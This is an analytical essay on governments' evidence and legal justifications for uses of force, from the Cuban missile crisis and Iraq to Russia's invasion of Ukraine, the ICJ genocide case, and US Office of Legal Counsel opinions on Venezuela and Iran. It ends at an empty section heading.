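Sometimes a government can show what it knows. In October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. On 25 October Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador, displayed enlargements in the Security Council after his Soviet counterpart refused to say whether the missiles existed. The United States based its legal case for the naval blockade on the approval of the Organization of American States, not on self-defence, but it still needed other governments to believe the missiles were there.

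Publishing the pictures revealed few secrets, because the Soviet Union had shot down a U-2 in 1960 and knew what the plane could do. But a photograph from a government with a stake in the dispute is not proof. Eighteen months earlier, Stevenson had shown the UN a picture of a bomber that a Cuban defector had supposedly flown to Florida. Stevenson did not know that the CIA had painted the Cuban markings on the plane. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, settled the matter in 1962 when he agreed within days to remove the missiles, though the photographs could not show what he had meant to do with them.

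The evidence was much harder to check in August 1998, when American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum. Al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa thirteen days earlier, and the United States said the factory was linked to Osama bin Laden and to chemical weapons. Green, drawing on Mary Ellen O'Connell's research, lists the strike among those for which the United States claimed to have "compelling" or "convincing" evidence. The main physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent had collected near the factory, in which a laboratory had found a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX.

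Outsiders had to trust the agent, the laboratory and the CIA's account of both. American officials damaged that trust by saying at first that the factory made no ordinary medicines, when it was a major supplier of them. A chemist working for the owner's lawyers found no trace of the chemical in samples from the site. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment, although President Clinton and his senior advisers still defended it.

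Sudan had asked the Security Council to send investigators. The United States opposed this, and none went. The need for secrecy can explain why the United States did not publish its evidence before the strike, but it is a poor reason for opposing an inspection of the ruins, because an inspection at that point could not delay the operation or warn the target.

### How certain were they about Iraq?

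In September 2002, American senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. Such estimates are the intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgments and typically take three to six months, but the agencies finished this one in about three weeks. They stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. In a passage that the Carnegie Endowment quotes, the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme because it found the evidence "inadequate". The public version left out many of the classified text's qualifications.

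On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, presented the American case against Iraq to the Security Council. He played intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs and drawings of trucks that he said were mobile laboratories for biological weapons. He assured the members that his statements rested on "solid sources". About two weeks later, American lawyers in The Hague showed similar satellite pictures to the judges in the oil platforms case. The judges heard experts from both sides, took eight months to decide, and were not persuaded. The Council had no such procedure for testing Powell's evidence.

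The drawings of the trucks relied mainly on an Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence would not let American officers question him, so the Americans worked from reports of his interviews and could not test evidence that they were asking the world to accept. The interviews led to roughly a hundred American intelligence reports, all from one man, which is the danger the Court described when it warned about reports with a single source. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

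Later inquiries found that analysts had overrated the evidence and that politicians had then overstated what the analysts told them. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the main judgments in the estimate "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting", according to Kerr (2004), in *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*. The committee blamed groupthink, which had left CIA analysts unable to consider that Iraq might have dismantled its programmes, as the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned* reported. When the committee later compared officials' speeches with the intelligence they had at the time, it found no support for several specific claims about Iraq's weapons, according to Crail, in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*.

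In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review found no deliberate distortion, but concluded that the government's public dossier on Iraq of September 2002 had relied on the intelligence more heavily than was justified and had left out warnings about how thin some of it was. Sir John Chilcot, who chaired the later Iraq Inquiry, said in *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* (2016) that ministers had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified" and that Iraq had posed no imminent threat in March 2003.

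Britain's legal case for invading Iraq rested on Iraqi breaches of Security Council resolutions, not on an imminent threat. But the Chilcot inquiry found that the precise basis on which Tony Blair had confirmed those breaches was unclear.

Blair probably believed what he said about the weapons. As late as 17 March, the chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee was telling him that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. But under Waxman's approach, it also matters whether the belief was reasonable. Chilcot said that nobody had challenged the assessments and that somebody should have. It is hard to call the belief reasonable, because the people who held it had months to test it and did not.

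### Was Iran about to attack?

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its Supreme Leader had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran had more enriched uranium than any other state without nuclear weapons ever had. President Trump said in June that she was wrong and that Iran had been very close to a bomb, and he ordered the strikes a few days later. A country can have most of the material for a bomb without deciding to build one, so the uranium alone did not refute her assessment.

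The evidence of an imminent nuclear threat was weaker still in February 2026. Shortly before the war, Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, said that Iran was "not enriching right now", though it was trying to reach the point where it could. Just Security reported that members of Congress who had heard the classified briefings said there was no evidence of an imminent threat. On 17 March Joe Kent, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned, saying that "Iran posed no imminent threat to our nation" and that he could not "in good conscience" support the war (Kim, 2026, *Joe Kent, top counterterrorism official, says Iran posed no imminent threat*).

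When US counterterrorism chief Joe Kent resigned over the Iran war, House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that Kent had clearly not been in the briefings, where officials had "exquisite intelligence" that this was a serious moment. The White House accused Kent of making many false claims, according to Zeale's *US counterterrorism chief Joe Kent resigns over Iran war*.

Neither Kent nor Johnson gave the public anything it could check. Kent's letter deserves some weight because he gave up a senior intelligence post to write it, but his field was terrorism, and Johnson may be right that he had not seen everything. Johnson's answer was vague, since a moment can be serious without an attack being imminent.

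Rubio's remark is better evidence because it went against his own government's case, although he was talking about uranium, not Iran's missiles. A government that cannot or will not show its evidence has a reason to choose a legal argument that needs less of it. This may help explain why the State Department did not rely on imminence.

### Can anyone check in time?

Keitner (2018), in *Explaining International Acts*, argues that officials who know they must explain an action publicly will take more care beforehand. She quotes Abram Chayes, the State Department's chief lawyer during the Cuban crisis, who called the need to justify an action "an important substantive check". But Iraq suggests that officials who expect to explain a war may also look for facts that will persuade people, and Powell's presentation contained many such facts.

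A duty to disclose evidence would go beyond what Article 51 requires. It would work best for evidence like the Cuban photographs. For more sensitive material, a government could at least publish how confident its analysts were and whether any agency disagreed, which would seldom expose a source. The government would still choose what to release, and it could claim it had no time. Confidential disclosure is quicker. In a speech that Keitner cites, the State Department lawyer Brian Egan said that governments mostly discuss the legal basis for military operations with each other in private. Legislators can also receive secret evidence, but the dispute over Iran shows the limits of this, because members of Congress contradicted each other after classified briefings.

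Independent inspectors can test a government's claims. In February 2003 Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Security Council that the movements of munitions in one of Powell's satellite pictures could just as easily have been routine. In March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported that documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were fakes. The inspectors had been back in Iraq for less than four months, and most of the Council wanted them to continue, but the invasion began less than two weeks after ElBaradei's report.

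Inspectors also need the suspected state to let them in, and they cannot inspect its intentions. An attack can make their work impossible. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the June 2025 bombing, so when the United States attacked again, outsiders knew less about Iran's uranium than they had before the first strikes.

Review after the event is the only one of these remedies that never delays a decision, so only it suits a state facing incoming missiles. Investigators can also read papers that a government could not publish at the time. But investigations are slow. The Senate committee's first report came sixteen months after the invasion of Iraq. Chilcot's inquiry took seven years and produced 2.6 million words, as MPR News' *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016) noted. He left the question of legality to a court, and none has been convened to decide it.

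When a government is caught exaggerating its evidence, a later government may suffer for it. In August 2013 the British government published an intelligence assessment that Syria had used chemical weapons and asked parliament to support a military response in principle. Prime Minister David Cameron admitted that Iraq had poisoned public opinion, and the Commons voted against him by 285 to 272. Less than three weeks later, UN inspectors confirmed that somebody had used the nerve agent sarin near Damascus. Members had other reasons to vote no, but the memory of Iraq made a better-founded claim harder to believe.

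Few of these cases were emergencies that left no time for outside checks. President Kennedy considered the Cuban photographs for six days before announcing the blockade. More than five months passed between the Iraq estimate and the invasion. When the bombing began in 2026, Just Security notes, Omani mediators expected technical talks with Iran to continue the following week. A government with even a few days can have officials who know the secrets argue the other side. The State Department's intelligence bureau had already done so on Iraq's nuclear programme in October 2002, in a dissent that anyone with access could read.

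## What did Russia gain from its legal case against Ukraine?

Most of the facts needed to test Russia's reasons for invading Ukraine on 24 February 2022 were public, including where NATO had its troops and who had armed the breakaway republics in eastern Ukraine. Russia reported to the Security Council on the day it attacked, much sooner than the United States did over Iran. In the Russian Federation's *Letter dated 24 February 2022 from the Permanent Representative* (2022), its ambassador attached the speech in which President Vladimir Putin had announced a "special military operation" to the Russian people that morning. The ambassador wrote that the speech informed them of measures of self-defence under Article 51, but he made no legal argument of his own.

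Putin made Russia's case in a speech meant to rouse the nation, so lawyers have had to pick out the legal claims. He said that Russia was defending itself against NATO, that it was helping the Donetsk and Luhansk "People's Republics" in the Donbas region at their request, and that it had to stop a "genocide" there.

### Defending Russia against NATO

Putin complained that NATO was moving its forces closer to Russia and that Ukraine, under foreign control, was becoming a hostile "anti-Russia". He recalled that the Soviet Union had tried to put off war in 1940 and 1941 and had then acted too late. He predicted that Ukraine would try to bring war to Crimea, which Russia had seized in 2014. He also listed Western wars over Yugoslavia, Iraq, Libya and Syria that he considered illegal. *Russia's Legal Arguments to Justify its Aggression Against Ukraine* (Värk, 2022) calls the claim that others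 have done it before Russia's favourite legal trick. Even if those wars were illegal, they are not evidence that anyone was about to attack Russia.

Russia could lawfully act in self-defence against NATO only if an attack had begun or was at least coming. The Lieber Institute's *Russia's "Special Military Operation" and the (Claimed) Right of Self-Defense* tests Russia's claim against even the permissive last-chance reading, which still requires that the enemy be able to attack and have decided to do so. There was no sign that NATO had decided to attack. Its deployments near the border were too small to threaten Russia's army, and Russia was still negotiating from a position of military strength. Putin was describing a danger that might arise one day, the kind that the United States claimed a right to forestall in its 2002 strategy.

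### Defending two new republics

The claim of collective self-defence took more preparation. Until 21 February 2022 Russia had officially treated Donetsk and Luhansk as parts of Ukraine and denied having troops there. That day Putin recognized them as independent states. By the end of 22 February Russia had signed and ratified mutual assistance treaties with both, their leaders had asked for help against Ukrainian "aggression", and the upper house of Russia's parliament had approved the use of troops abroad. Värk infers from this speed that officials had prepared all the documents well in advance.

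These steps gave Russia the request for help that the International Court of Justice (ICJ) had required in the Nicaragua case. But only a state can make such a request, and the two republics were not states. They existed because Russia had backed their fighters since 2014, and international lawyers doubt that a territory is a state if outsiders split it off by force and it still depends on them. Russia also could not easily argue that the people of the Donbas had a right to their own state, since Putin had long maintained that Russians and Ukrainians were a single people. The Soviet Union had used a similar tactic against Finland in 1939.

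Even if the republics had been states, Russia would have had to show that the invasion was necessary and proportionate. The UN human rights office counted 25 civilian deaths from the Donbas conflict in all of 2021, far fewer than in the conflict's first years. Putin had also just ordered Russian "peacekeepers" into the region. Defending Donetsk did not require an assault on Kyiv, some 600 kilometres away.

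The legal argument does not seem to have changed Russia's plan. Russia had gathered more than 150,000 troops around Ukraine before it recognized the Donetsk and Luhansk republics as independent states. Putin said in his speech that Russia did not intend to occupy Ukrainian territory. But on 30 September 2022, about seven months after recognizing the two republics it claimed to be defending, Russia annexed them, along with the regions of Kherson and Zaporizhzhia.

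### The charge of genocide

Genocide means acts intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The UN human rights office counted about 3,400 civilians killed on both sides of the front between 2014 and 2021. Some of the attacks that killed them may have been war crimes, but deaths from shelling and mines in a war between two armed forces are not evidence of a plan to destroy Russian speakers in the Donbas.

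Even if Ukraine had been committing genocide, Russia would not clearly have been entitled to invade. The Genocide Convention of 1948 obliges states to prevent and punish genocide, but does not mention force. Russia also could not easily use the British argument for humanitarian intervention, because Russia had opposed NATO's war over Kosovo.

Russia's accusation of genocide added little to its legal case, and it allowed Ukraine to sue at the International Court of Justice (ICJ). Ukraine could not sue over the invasion as such, because Russia does not accept the ICJ's general jurisdiction. But under Article IX of the Genocide Convention, any party may bring a dispute about the treaty to the Court. The Soviet Union opted out of that article when it joined the convention but reversed this in 1989, so the article binds Russia. Ukraine sued on 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion began.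 It asked the judges to declare that no genocide had taken place in the Donbas and that Russia could not lawfully use force on the basis of a false accusation.

### What Russia told the judges

Russia did not attend the first hearing, on 7 March. In a document sent to the Court that day, the Russian Federation (2022) complained that it had been given only a few days to prepare and denied having relied on the Genocide Convention. It said its operation was based on Article 51 and customary law. The Leaflet's *Russia claims 'self-defence' as its objective of attacking Ukraine* quotes the document's argument that "a reference to genocide is not equal to the invocation of the Convention". Russia also said that Putin had been addressing the citizens of Russia and had not mentioned the treaty.

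Putin had not mentioned the Convention in his speech. But Russia had sent the speech to the Security Council as its official explanation of the war, so it could hardly dismiss it as meant only for a domestic audience. Ukraine's *Application instituting proceedings* collected similar statements by Russia's foreign minister and its UN ambassador. Russia's ambassador to the European Union had told an interviewer that the legal definition of genocide "fits pretty well". Since 2014, a Russian state investigative body had also been opening criminal cases against Ukrainian officials in which it cited the Convention by name.

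The ICJ's judges relied on several of these statements in their order of 16 March, *Allegations of Genocide under the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment* (2022). They found that the two governments seemed to have a dispute about the Convention. They had seen no evidence of genocide in Ukraine, and they doubted that the Convention allowed a state to use force on its own to stop genocide. They ordered Russia to suspend its military operations immediately, by 13 votes to 2, with the Russian and Chinese judges dissenting.

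Russia went on fighting. According to Interfax's *UN court's ruling binding for countries participating in dispute* (2022), Konstantin Kosachyov, a deputy speaker of the upper house, said the ruling did not bind Russia because it had not consented to the case. He was mistaken, since Russia had consented through Article IX.

### How the case shrank and then grew

Russia came to court in September 2023 to argue that the judges had no jurisdiction. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Lashes Ukraine at Top UN Court in 'Genocide' Case* (2023), its representative said that the accusation of abusing the Genocide Convention "couldn't be further from the truth". Russia won the point that mattered most to it on 2 February 2024, when the judges held by 12 votes to 4 that they could not rule on whether the invasion had broken the treaty (ICJ, *Allegations of Genocide under the Convention on the Prevention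 and Punishment*, 2024). They reasoned that even if Russia had lied about genocide to justify a war, it would not have violated a duty to prevent and punish genocide. Invoking a treaty abusively defeats the argument based on it but does not in itself breach the treaty. Any rules that the invasion broke were rules on the use of force, which the Convention does not contain.

Ukraine was left with a much smaller claim, which asks the court to declare that there is no credible evidence that Ukraine committed genocide in the Donbas. But the judges also said that a state cannot use its duty to prevent genocide to go beyond what the rest of international law permits. Russia escaped a ruling on the invasion by arguing that the Genocide Convention has nothing to do with the use of force, and it can no longer plausibly cite the Convention to justify using force itself.

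Russia had also told the Court that it had never sought to hold Ukraine responsible for genocide under the Convention. But on 18 November 2024, nine months after the judgment, it filed eight counter-claims that accuse Ukraine of committing genocide, inciting it, and failing to prevent or punish it, and asked for reparations. In December 2025 the judges agreed by 11 votes to 4 to hear the counter-claims, because they concern the same region, events and treaty as Ukraine's request.

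*ICJ's Recent Order in Ukraine v Russia Genocide Case* (Donets, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, 2026) objects that the proceedings have become lopsided, because Russia may now ask the Court to hold Ukraine responsible for breaking the Convention, while the 2024 judgment bars Ukraine from asking the same about Russia. This procedural complaint is fair, but the counter-claims also expose Russia to a defeat it could have avoided by only defending itself. Russia must prove genocide with "fully conclusive" evidence, a standard that almost nobody has met. The Court first found that a state had committed genocide in November 2026, when it ruled against Myanmar over its treatment of the Rohingya minority (Justice in Conflict, *What the ICJ's ruling means for our understanding of genocide*, 2026).

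Foysal (2026), in *The Ukrainian Genocide Allegations Case Revisited after the Russia's Counter-claims Admissibility Order*, expects Russia to fail and thinks that failure would imply, on Russia's own terms, that the invasion was illegal. This overstates what is at stake, because the invasion would have been unlawful even if Russia had proved genocide. A Russian defeat would still have some value to Ukraine because it would remove a pretext for the invasion. Foysal also thinks the judges could find that Ukraine did not commit genocide but that some credible evidence pointed that way, an outcome that would suit Russia better.

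Ukraine's written reply is due on 7 December 2026 and Russia's answer a year later, according to the ICJ's *The Court finds that the counter-claims submitted by the Russian Federation are* (2025). The judges are therefore unlikely to decide before 2028, six years after the invasion.

### How governments voted

The Security Council voted on a draft resolution against the attack on 25 February 2022, a day after it began. The sponsors had changed "condemns" to "deplores" in the hope that China would abstain, and China did, along with India and the United Arab Emirates. Eleven members voted in favour and Russia vetoed the draft. Two days later the same eleven called an emergency session of the General Assembly, a procedural step that no permanent member can veto. The American delegate said that Moscow could not veto the Charter, according to the United Nations summary of that meeting.

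| Date | What the General Assembly resolution did | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2022 | Deplored the aggression and demanded withdrawal | 141 | 5 | 35 |
| 7 April 2022 | Suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council | 93 | 24 | 58 |
| 12 October 2022 | Rejected the annexation of four regions | 143 | 5 | 35 |
| 14 November 2022 | Called for Russia to pay reparations | 94 | 14 | 73 |
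| 23 February 2023 | Demanded withdrawal again | 141 | 7 | 32 |
| 24 February 2025 | Demanded withdrawal again (Ukrainian and European text) | 93 | 18 | 65 |
| 24 February 2025 | Called for peace (American text, as amended) | 93 | 8 | 73 |

Only Belarus, Eritrea, North Korea and Syria voted with Russia in March 2022. In 1980, when the Assembly called for foreign troops to leave Afghanistan after the Soviet invasion, 18 states voted against. Russia no longer has the Soviet Union's bloc of allies, which probably explains the difference better than the quality of either legal case.

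Abstentions depended heavily on what a resolution contained. In 2022 and 2023, between 32 and 35 states abstained when the Assembly restated the rule against invasion or annexation, but 58 abstained when it punished Russia and 73 when it demanded money. The extra abstainers went back to voting for a Russian withdrawal in February 2023, which they would not have done if they had come to believe that Russia was defending itself. They seem to have accepted the rule but objected to the penalties.

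By February 2025 support for Ukraine in the General Assembly had fallen from 141 votes to 93, and the United States was among the 18 states that voted against Ukraine's text. President Trump's administration wanted to broker a settlement and had offered a shorter draft that did not blame Russia. When the Assembly added a reference to Russia's full-scale invasion, the United States abstained on its own resolution. The Security Council adopted the original American wording the same day by ten votes to none, with five European members abstaining. Washington did not endorse Russia's claim of self-defence, and Russia had offered no new legal argument to explain the change.

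### Why did 35 states abstain?

There is little evidence for Värk's worry that distant governments may find Russia's formalities good enough because many of them overlook the details of how a new state came into being. Before Russia annexed the two republics, Syria and North Korea were the only other UN members to recognize them, and both had voted against the March resolution. None of the 35 abstaining states had accepted that the republics were states, which Russia's claim of collective self-defence depended on. Kazakhstan, a military ally of Russia that abstained, rejected the idea openly in June 2022, when President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, sitting beside Putin on a stage in St Petersburg, said his country would not recognize "quasi-states" such as Donetsk and Luhansk.

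Other governments abstained for reasons unrelated to the speech. India bought nearly half of its imported weapons from Russia and needed to evacuate about 20,000 citizens, most of them students, from Ukraine. Its ambassador told the Council that all states should respect the Charter and each other's sovereignty, which did not support Russia's legal case. Some diplomats suspected that the United Arab Emirates had abstained in exchange for Russia's vote three days later for a resolution against Yemen's Houthi rebels. South Africa said that the Assembly's resolution did not do enough to encourage negotiations.

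China came closest to repeating what Putin had said. Its ambassador told the Council that, after five rounds of NATO expansion, Russia had legitimate security concerns that deserved attention. But he called for respect for every state's sovereignty and did not say that Russia had acted in self-defence. The complaint about NATO appealed to governments that distrusted the West, and they could repeat it without calling the invasion lawful. Russia could have made the same complaint without citing Article 51.

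The legal case did not bring Russia troops either. Belarus, which depended on Moscow, let Russian forces attack from its territory. North Korea sent more than 10,000 soldiers in late 2024 and later announced that they had fought to recover Kursk, the Russian region that Ukrainian forces had entered in August 2024. North Korea cited a defence treaty with Russia that refers to Article 51. Like Britain over Iran in 2026, it relied on a later attack rather than its partner's original reasons for war. Its argument was much weaker than Britain's because Ukraine entered Kursk in self-defence, and states have no right of self-defence against a lawful act of self-defence.

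### Failure abroad, use at home

Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, made three legal arguments for its use of force and persuaded almost nobody. Those who think the ban on force is strong can cite this failure, and can add that Russia left the ban itself intact by claiming a recognized exception. Sceptics can reply that Russia did not need to persuade anyone. It needed enough governments to stay neutral and keep trading with it, as India, China and the Gulf states did. Neutrality did matter more to Russia than votes, but these governments had strong material reasons to stay neutral, and there is no sign that the legal case influenced them.

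The same claims did better with Russians. In a March 2022 poll by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, 81% said they supported the actions of the armed forces. Of those supporters, 43% said Russia had to protect Russian speakers, and 25% said it was preventing an attack on itself. Both reasons repeat claims from Putin's speech without the legal language. Such figures may be unreliable, because by then Russians could go to prison for up to fifteen years for spreading "false information" about the army. State television had also been telling viewers about atrocities in the Donbas since 2014, so many viewers probably already believed the charge of genocide when Putin gave it as a reason for war.

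Russia has continued to use the charge at home. Israel National News (2025) reported that in December 2025 Russian prosecutors announced an indictment of Ukrainian officials for genocide and accused them of killing 5,000 civilians since 2014. That same month the state news agency TASS said the ICJ had in effect recognized the validity of Moscow's arguments by admitting the counter-claims, although the judges had only agreed to hear them.

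## Do US government legal opinions restrain the president?

American presidents take private legal advice on using force, chiefly from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a small unit of the Justice Department whose opinions the rest of the executive branch treats as binding. American judges have stayed out of disputes over whether a president may start a war, so OLC often makes the final legal judgment before an attack. Its lawyers mainly consider whether the president needs approval from Congress, not whether the UN Charter allows the attack.

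### Congress and the sixty days

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, raise armies and pay for them, and makes the president commander in chief. Congress last declared war in 1942. It has authorized some later wars by statute, including both wars against Iraq, but presidents have fought others without its approval.

In 1973, after years of war in Vietnam, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto. It requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into "hostilities" and to end unauthorized fighting within 60 days of that report. It also let Congress end a war sooner by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass and the president cannot veto. But in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a similar device in an immigration case. Congress now uses joint resolutions, which the president can veto, so it needs two-thirds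 of each house to stop a war over a veto. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* calls this a complete inversion of the Constitution, under which a president needs a majority in Congress to start a war.

The sixty-day limit applies without a vote in Congress, so a president who wants to keep fighting has a strong reason to argue that the fighting does not count as hostilities.

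### A test built from approvals

OLC lets the president use force without Congress on two conditions. The operation must serve an important national interest, and its expected "nature, scope, and duration" must fall short of war in the constitutional sense. OLC seldom questions a president's view of the national interest, so any real limit must come from the second condition.

That condition dates from a 1994 opinion on Haiti. President Clinton had sent troops to restore the country's elected president, and Haiti's military rulers gave way at the last moment, so the troops landed without a fight. As Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers* explains, OLC found that the deployment did not go against the will of Congress and was not a war, partly because no bombardment came before it.

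In March 2011 the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) advised that President Obama could bomb Libya. Its opinion, *Authority to Use Military Force in Libya* (2011), cites two national interests, stability in the Middle East and the credibility of the UN Security Council, which had just authorized force. OLC said that only "prolonged and substantial" engagements would count as war, typically those that put American forces at significant risk for a long time. It thought the Libya operation fell short of war because no ground troops would take part, except perhaps to rescue airmen, and few Americans were likely to be killed.

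In 2018 OLC applied the same test to American strikes on Syria's chemical weapons facilities. The Security Council had not authorized the strikes. OLC treated the military's plans to limit casualties and avoid escalation as factors in the operation's favour, and repeated an earlier warning that sending ground troops was a different and more problematic kind of intervention.

| Operation | Ground troops | Bombing | Security Council authorization |
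|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti, 1994 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Libya, 2011 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Syria, 2018 | No | Yes | No |
| Venezuela, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |

Just Security points out that OLC usually writes down its approvals but not its refusals, and that it lists relevant factors without setting a limit on any of them. Its lawyers can therefore cite whatever part of an earlier operation resembles the new one.

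### Seizing Venezuela's president

On 3 January 2026, American aircraft bombed targets in Venezuela while Delta Force, an Army special operations unit, seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, in Caracas. The United States had charged Maduro with drug trafficking. OLC had approved the raid in a 22-page memo to the legal adviser of the National Security Council, dated 23 December 2025, according to WTOP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026). OLC treated the operation as military help for law enforcement.

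On the UN Charter, OLC relied on a 1989 opinion by William Barr, then its head. Barr had concluded that the president could order the FBI to arrest people abroad even if this broke the Charter's ban on force, because the ban did not restrict him under American law. His opinion reversed a 1980 OLC opinion. OLC therefore said in its 2025 memo that it did not need to decide whether the raid would violate international law.

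The law professor Ryan Goodman objects that Barr confused whether courts can enforce the Charter with whether the president must obey it. Even if American courts cannot enforce it against a president, the Charter is a treaty that the United States ratified, and the Constitution requires the president to "take care" that the laws are faithfully executed. The objection is persuasive because an act can be unlawful even if no judge will stop it. Lawyers who advise a president before an attack should be able to say whether it breaks a treaty.

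OLC did not claim that the United States was defending itself. It acknowledged that the raid would be a use of force and that military commanders had not described Maduro's actions as a direct or imminent threat to American forces. Intelligence agencies "had difficulty corroborating" reports that Maduro personally directed drug trafficking, an allegation that was much of the reason for seizing him. OLC had seen no intelligence that weapons in Venezuela would soon be used against the United States. It mentioned regional instability, a factor in earlier opinions, but recognized that Venezuela's recent military moves were a response to the American naval build-up.

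On the question of war, OLC admitted that the plan involved ground troops, the kind of force most likely to require approval from Congress. It cited Haiti as a case in which ground troops had not amounted to war, and Libya as a case in which much heavier bombing had not. But OLC had relied on the absence of bombing in Haiti in 1994, and on the absence of a ground invasion in Libya in 2011. The Venezuelan operation involved both bombing and ground troops, so neither precedent covered it.

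OLC could reply that it weighs all the factors together, and that a raid of a few hours is far shorter than the bombing of Libya. That is a fair argument about duration if the raid succeeds, but if it fails, the United States might have to rescue its soldiers or deal with a collapsing state. OLC called the risk that the raid would lead to war the hardest part of its analysis. Officials had assured its lawyers that there was no contingency plan for heavy American losses or civil unrest in Venezuela, and OLC took this as a reason to think the operation would not become a war. Careful planning had helped the legal case in 2018, but under the 2025 reasoning a president can get approval more easily by planning less.

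OLC also expected significant resistance, including from as many as 75 anti-aircraft sites, but thought that even losing the whole strike force would probably not cause enough casualties to amount to war. It compared such a loss with 40,934 American casualties in Vietnam. By that standard, hardly any operation since Vietnam would have needed Congress's approval.

Maurer (2026), in *This OLC Opinion Is 'Bullshit'*, uses the word in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of a statement made without concern for whether it is true. He objects that on most of the important points OLC cited only its own earlier opinions. An office that relies mostly on its past approvals is likely to approve the next use of force too. Some of this reliance is unavoidable, since judges have said little about when presidents may use force. But Maurer lists Supreme Court cases on presidential power that OLC could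 have discussed, and under its own guidelines it should consider the text and history of the Constitution.

### When is a war not "hostilities"?

Congress did not define "hostilities" in the War Powers Resolution. The House committee that drafted it said it chose the word over "armed conflict" because "hostilities" was broader, and included confrontations where nobody had fired yet but there was a clear danger of fighting. In 1975 the State Department told Congress that hostilities meant American units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with hostile forces. Presidents have preferred this definition, which Congress never enacted.

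Administrations have also treated long conflicts as a series of short ones. When American and Iranian forces clashed in the Gulf in 1987 and 1988, the Reagan administration reported each clash to Congress as a separate event, so the War Powers Resolution's sixty-day limit kept restarting. Later, in the Oil Platforms case, American lawyers by contrast asked the International Court of Justice to treat Iran's attacks as one recurring pattern.

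American forces were still bombing Libya in May 2011 when the War Powers Resolution's sixty-day limit on unauthorized hostilities ran out. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) thought that the operations were hostilities, but Obama sided with other government lawyers who thought they were not. These lawyers argued that the mission, the danger to American forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected this argument in legislation it approved with bipartisan support. Under the lawyers' reasoning, a president could continue a limited bombing campaign indefinitely without congressional approval if the other side could not fire back.

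The Trump administration used similar reasoning in November 2025 about its strikes on boats that it said were carrying drugs in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. An official told the Washington Post that the strikes were not hostilities because the drones attacked from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger Americans. But the administration had reported the first strike under the War Powers Resolution in September, and Just Security argues that it could only have done so because it considered that strike hostilities.

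The sixty-day limit for the war on Iran expired on 1 May 2026. That day Trump wrote to Congress that there had been no exchange of fire since a ceasefire on 7 April and that the hostilities "have terminated". But the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and on 19 April an American destroyer had fired on an Iranian ship, which marines then seized. According to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times between the ceasefire and 5 May. Trump's claim was therefore doubtful even under the 1975 definition.

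It also fitted badly with the State Department's argument ten days earlier, made to defend the war under international law, that the armed conflict with Iran had continued through an earlier ceasefire. In a letter that Senator Kelly's office (2026) released in June, 38 senators quoted the department's test for the end of a conflict, which depends on whether the parties really intend to stop and whether they are still planning or threatening to fight. They noted that Trump's defence secretary was describing American forces as "locked and loaded". Although "armed conflict" and "hostilities" are terms from different laws, it is hard to see how the armed conflict could continue after the hostilities had ended, because Congress had chosen "hostilities" as the broader term.

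### What remains secret

The Justice Department published the Venezuela memo, with many redactions, ten days after the raid. The memo, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Proposed War Department Operation to Support Law Enforcement Efforts in Venezuela* (2025), opens by adopting the analysis of earlier opinions on Trump's campaign against drug cartels, without repeating it. Readers cannot fully check the memo's reasoning because they have not seen those opinions.

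The opinion on the boat strikes is the most important of these. The strikes had killed 234 people by the end of September 2026, yet the administration, which showed the opinion to members of Congress, withheld it from the public. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and two other groups sued for its release. *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that on 30 September Judge Paul Engelmayer, in New York, rejected the government's claims that attorney-client privilege and the confidentiality of internal deliberations protected it. He found strong evidence that the Defense Department was treating the opinion as its effective law on the strikes, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026). But he did not order its publication, because he first wanted to read it in private and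 decide whether it was protected as advice to the president. In late October he was also asking who had reviewed it.

Some of the opinion's reasoning may already be visible. The Venezuela memo states, in an aside about the boat strikes, that the law of war permits the death of civilians who take part in hostilities by "assisting in war-sustaining activities". In Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum*, the former State Department lawyer Charlie Trumbull and the law professor Michael Schmitt dispute this reading. They warn that an enemy could use the same standard to justify killing Americans who work in arms factories.

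A secret opinion can still protect the people who carry out the strikes. Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield* compares OLC's power to an advance pardon, because officials who rely on its advice can expect the Justice Department not to prosecute them. This protection is the clearest practical effect of an OLC opinion, and it makes force easier to use.

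### How Congress responded

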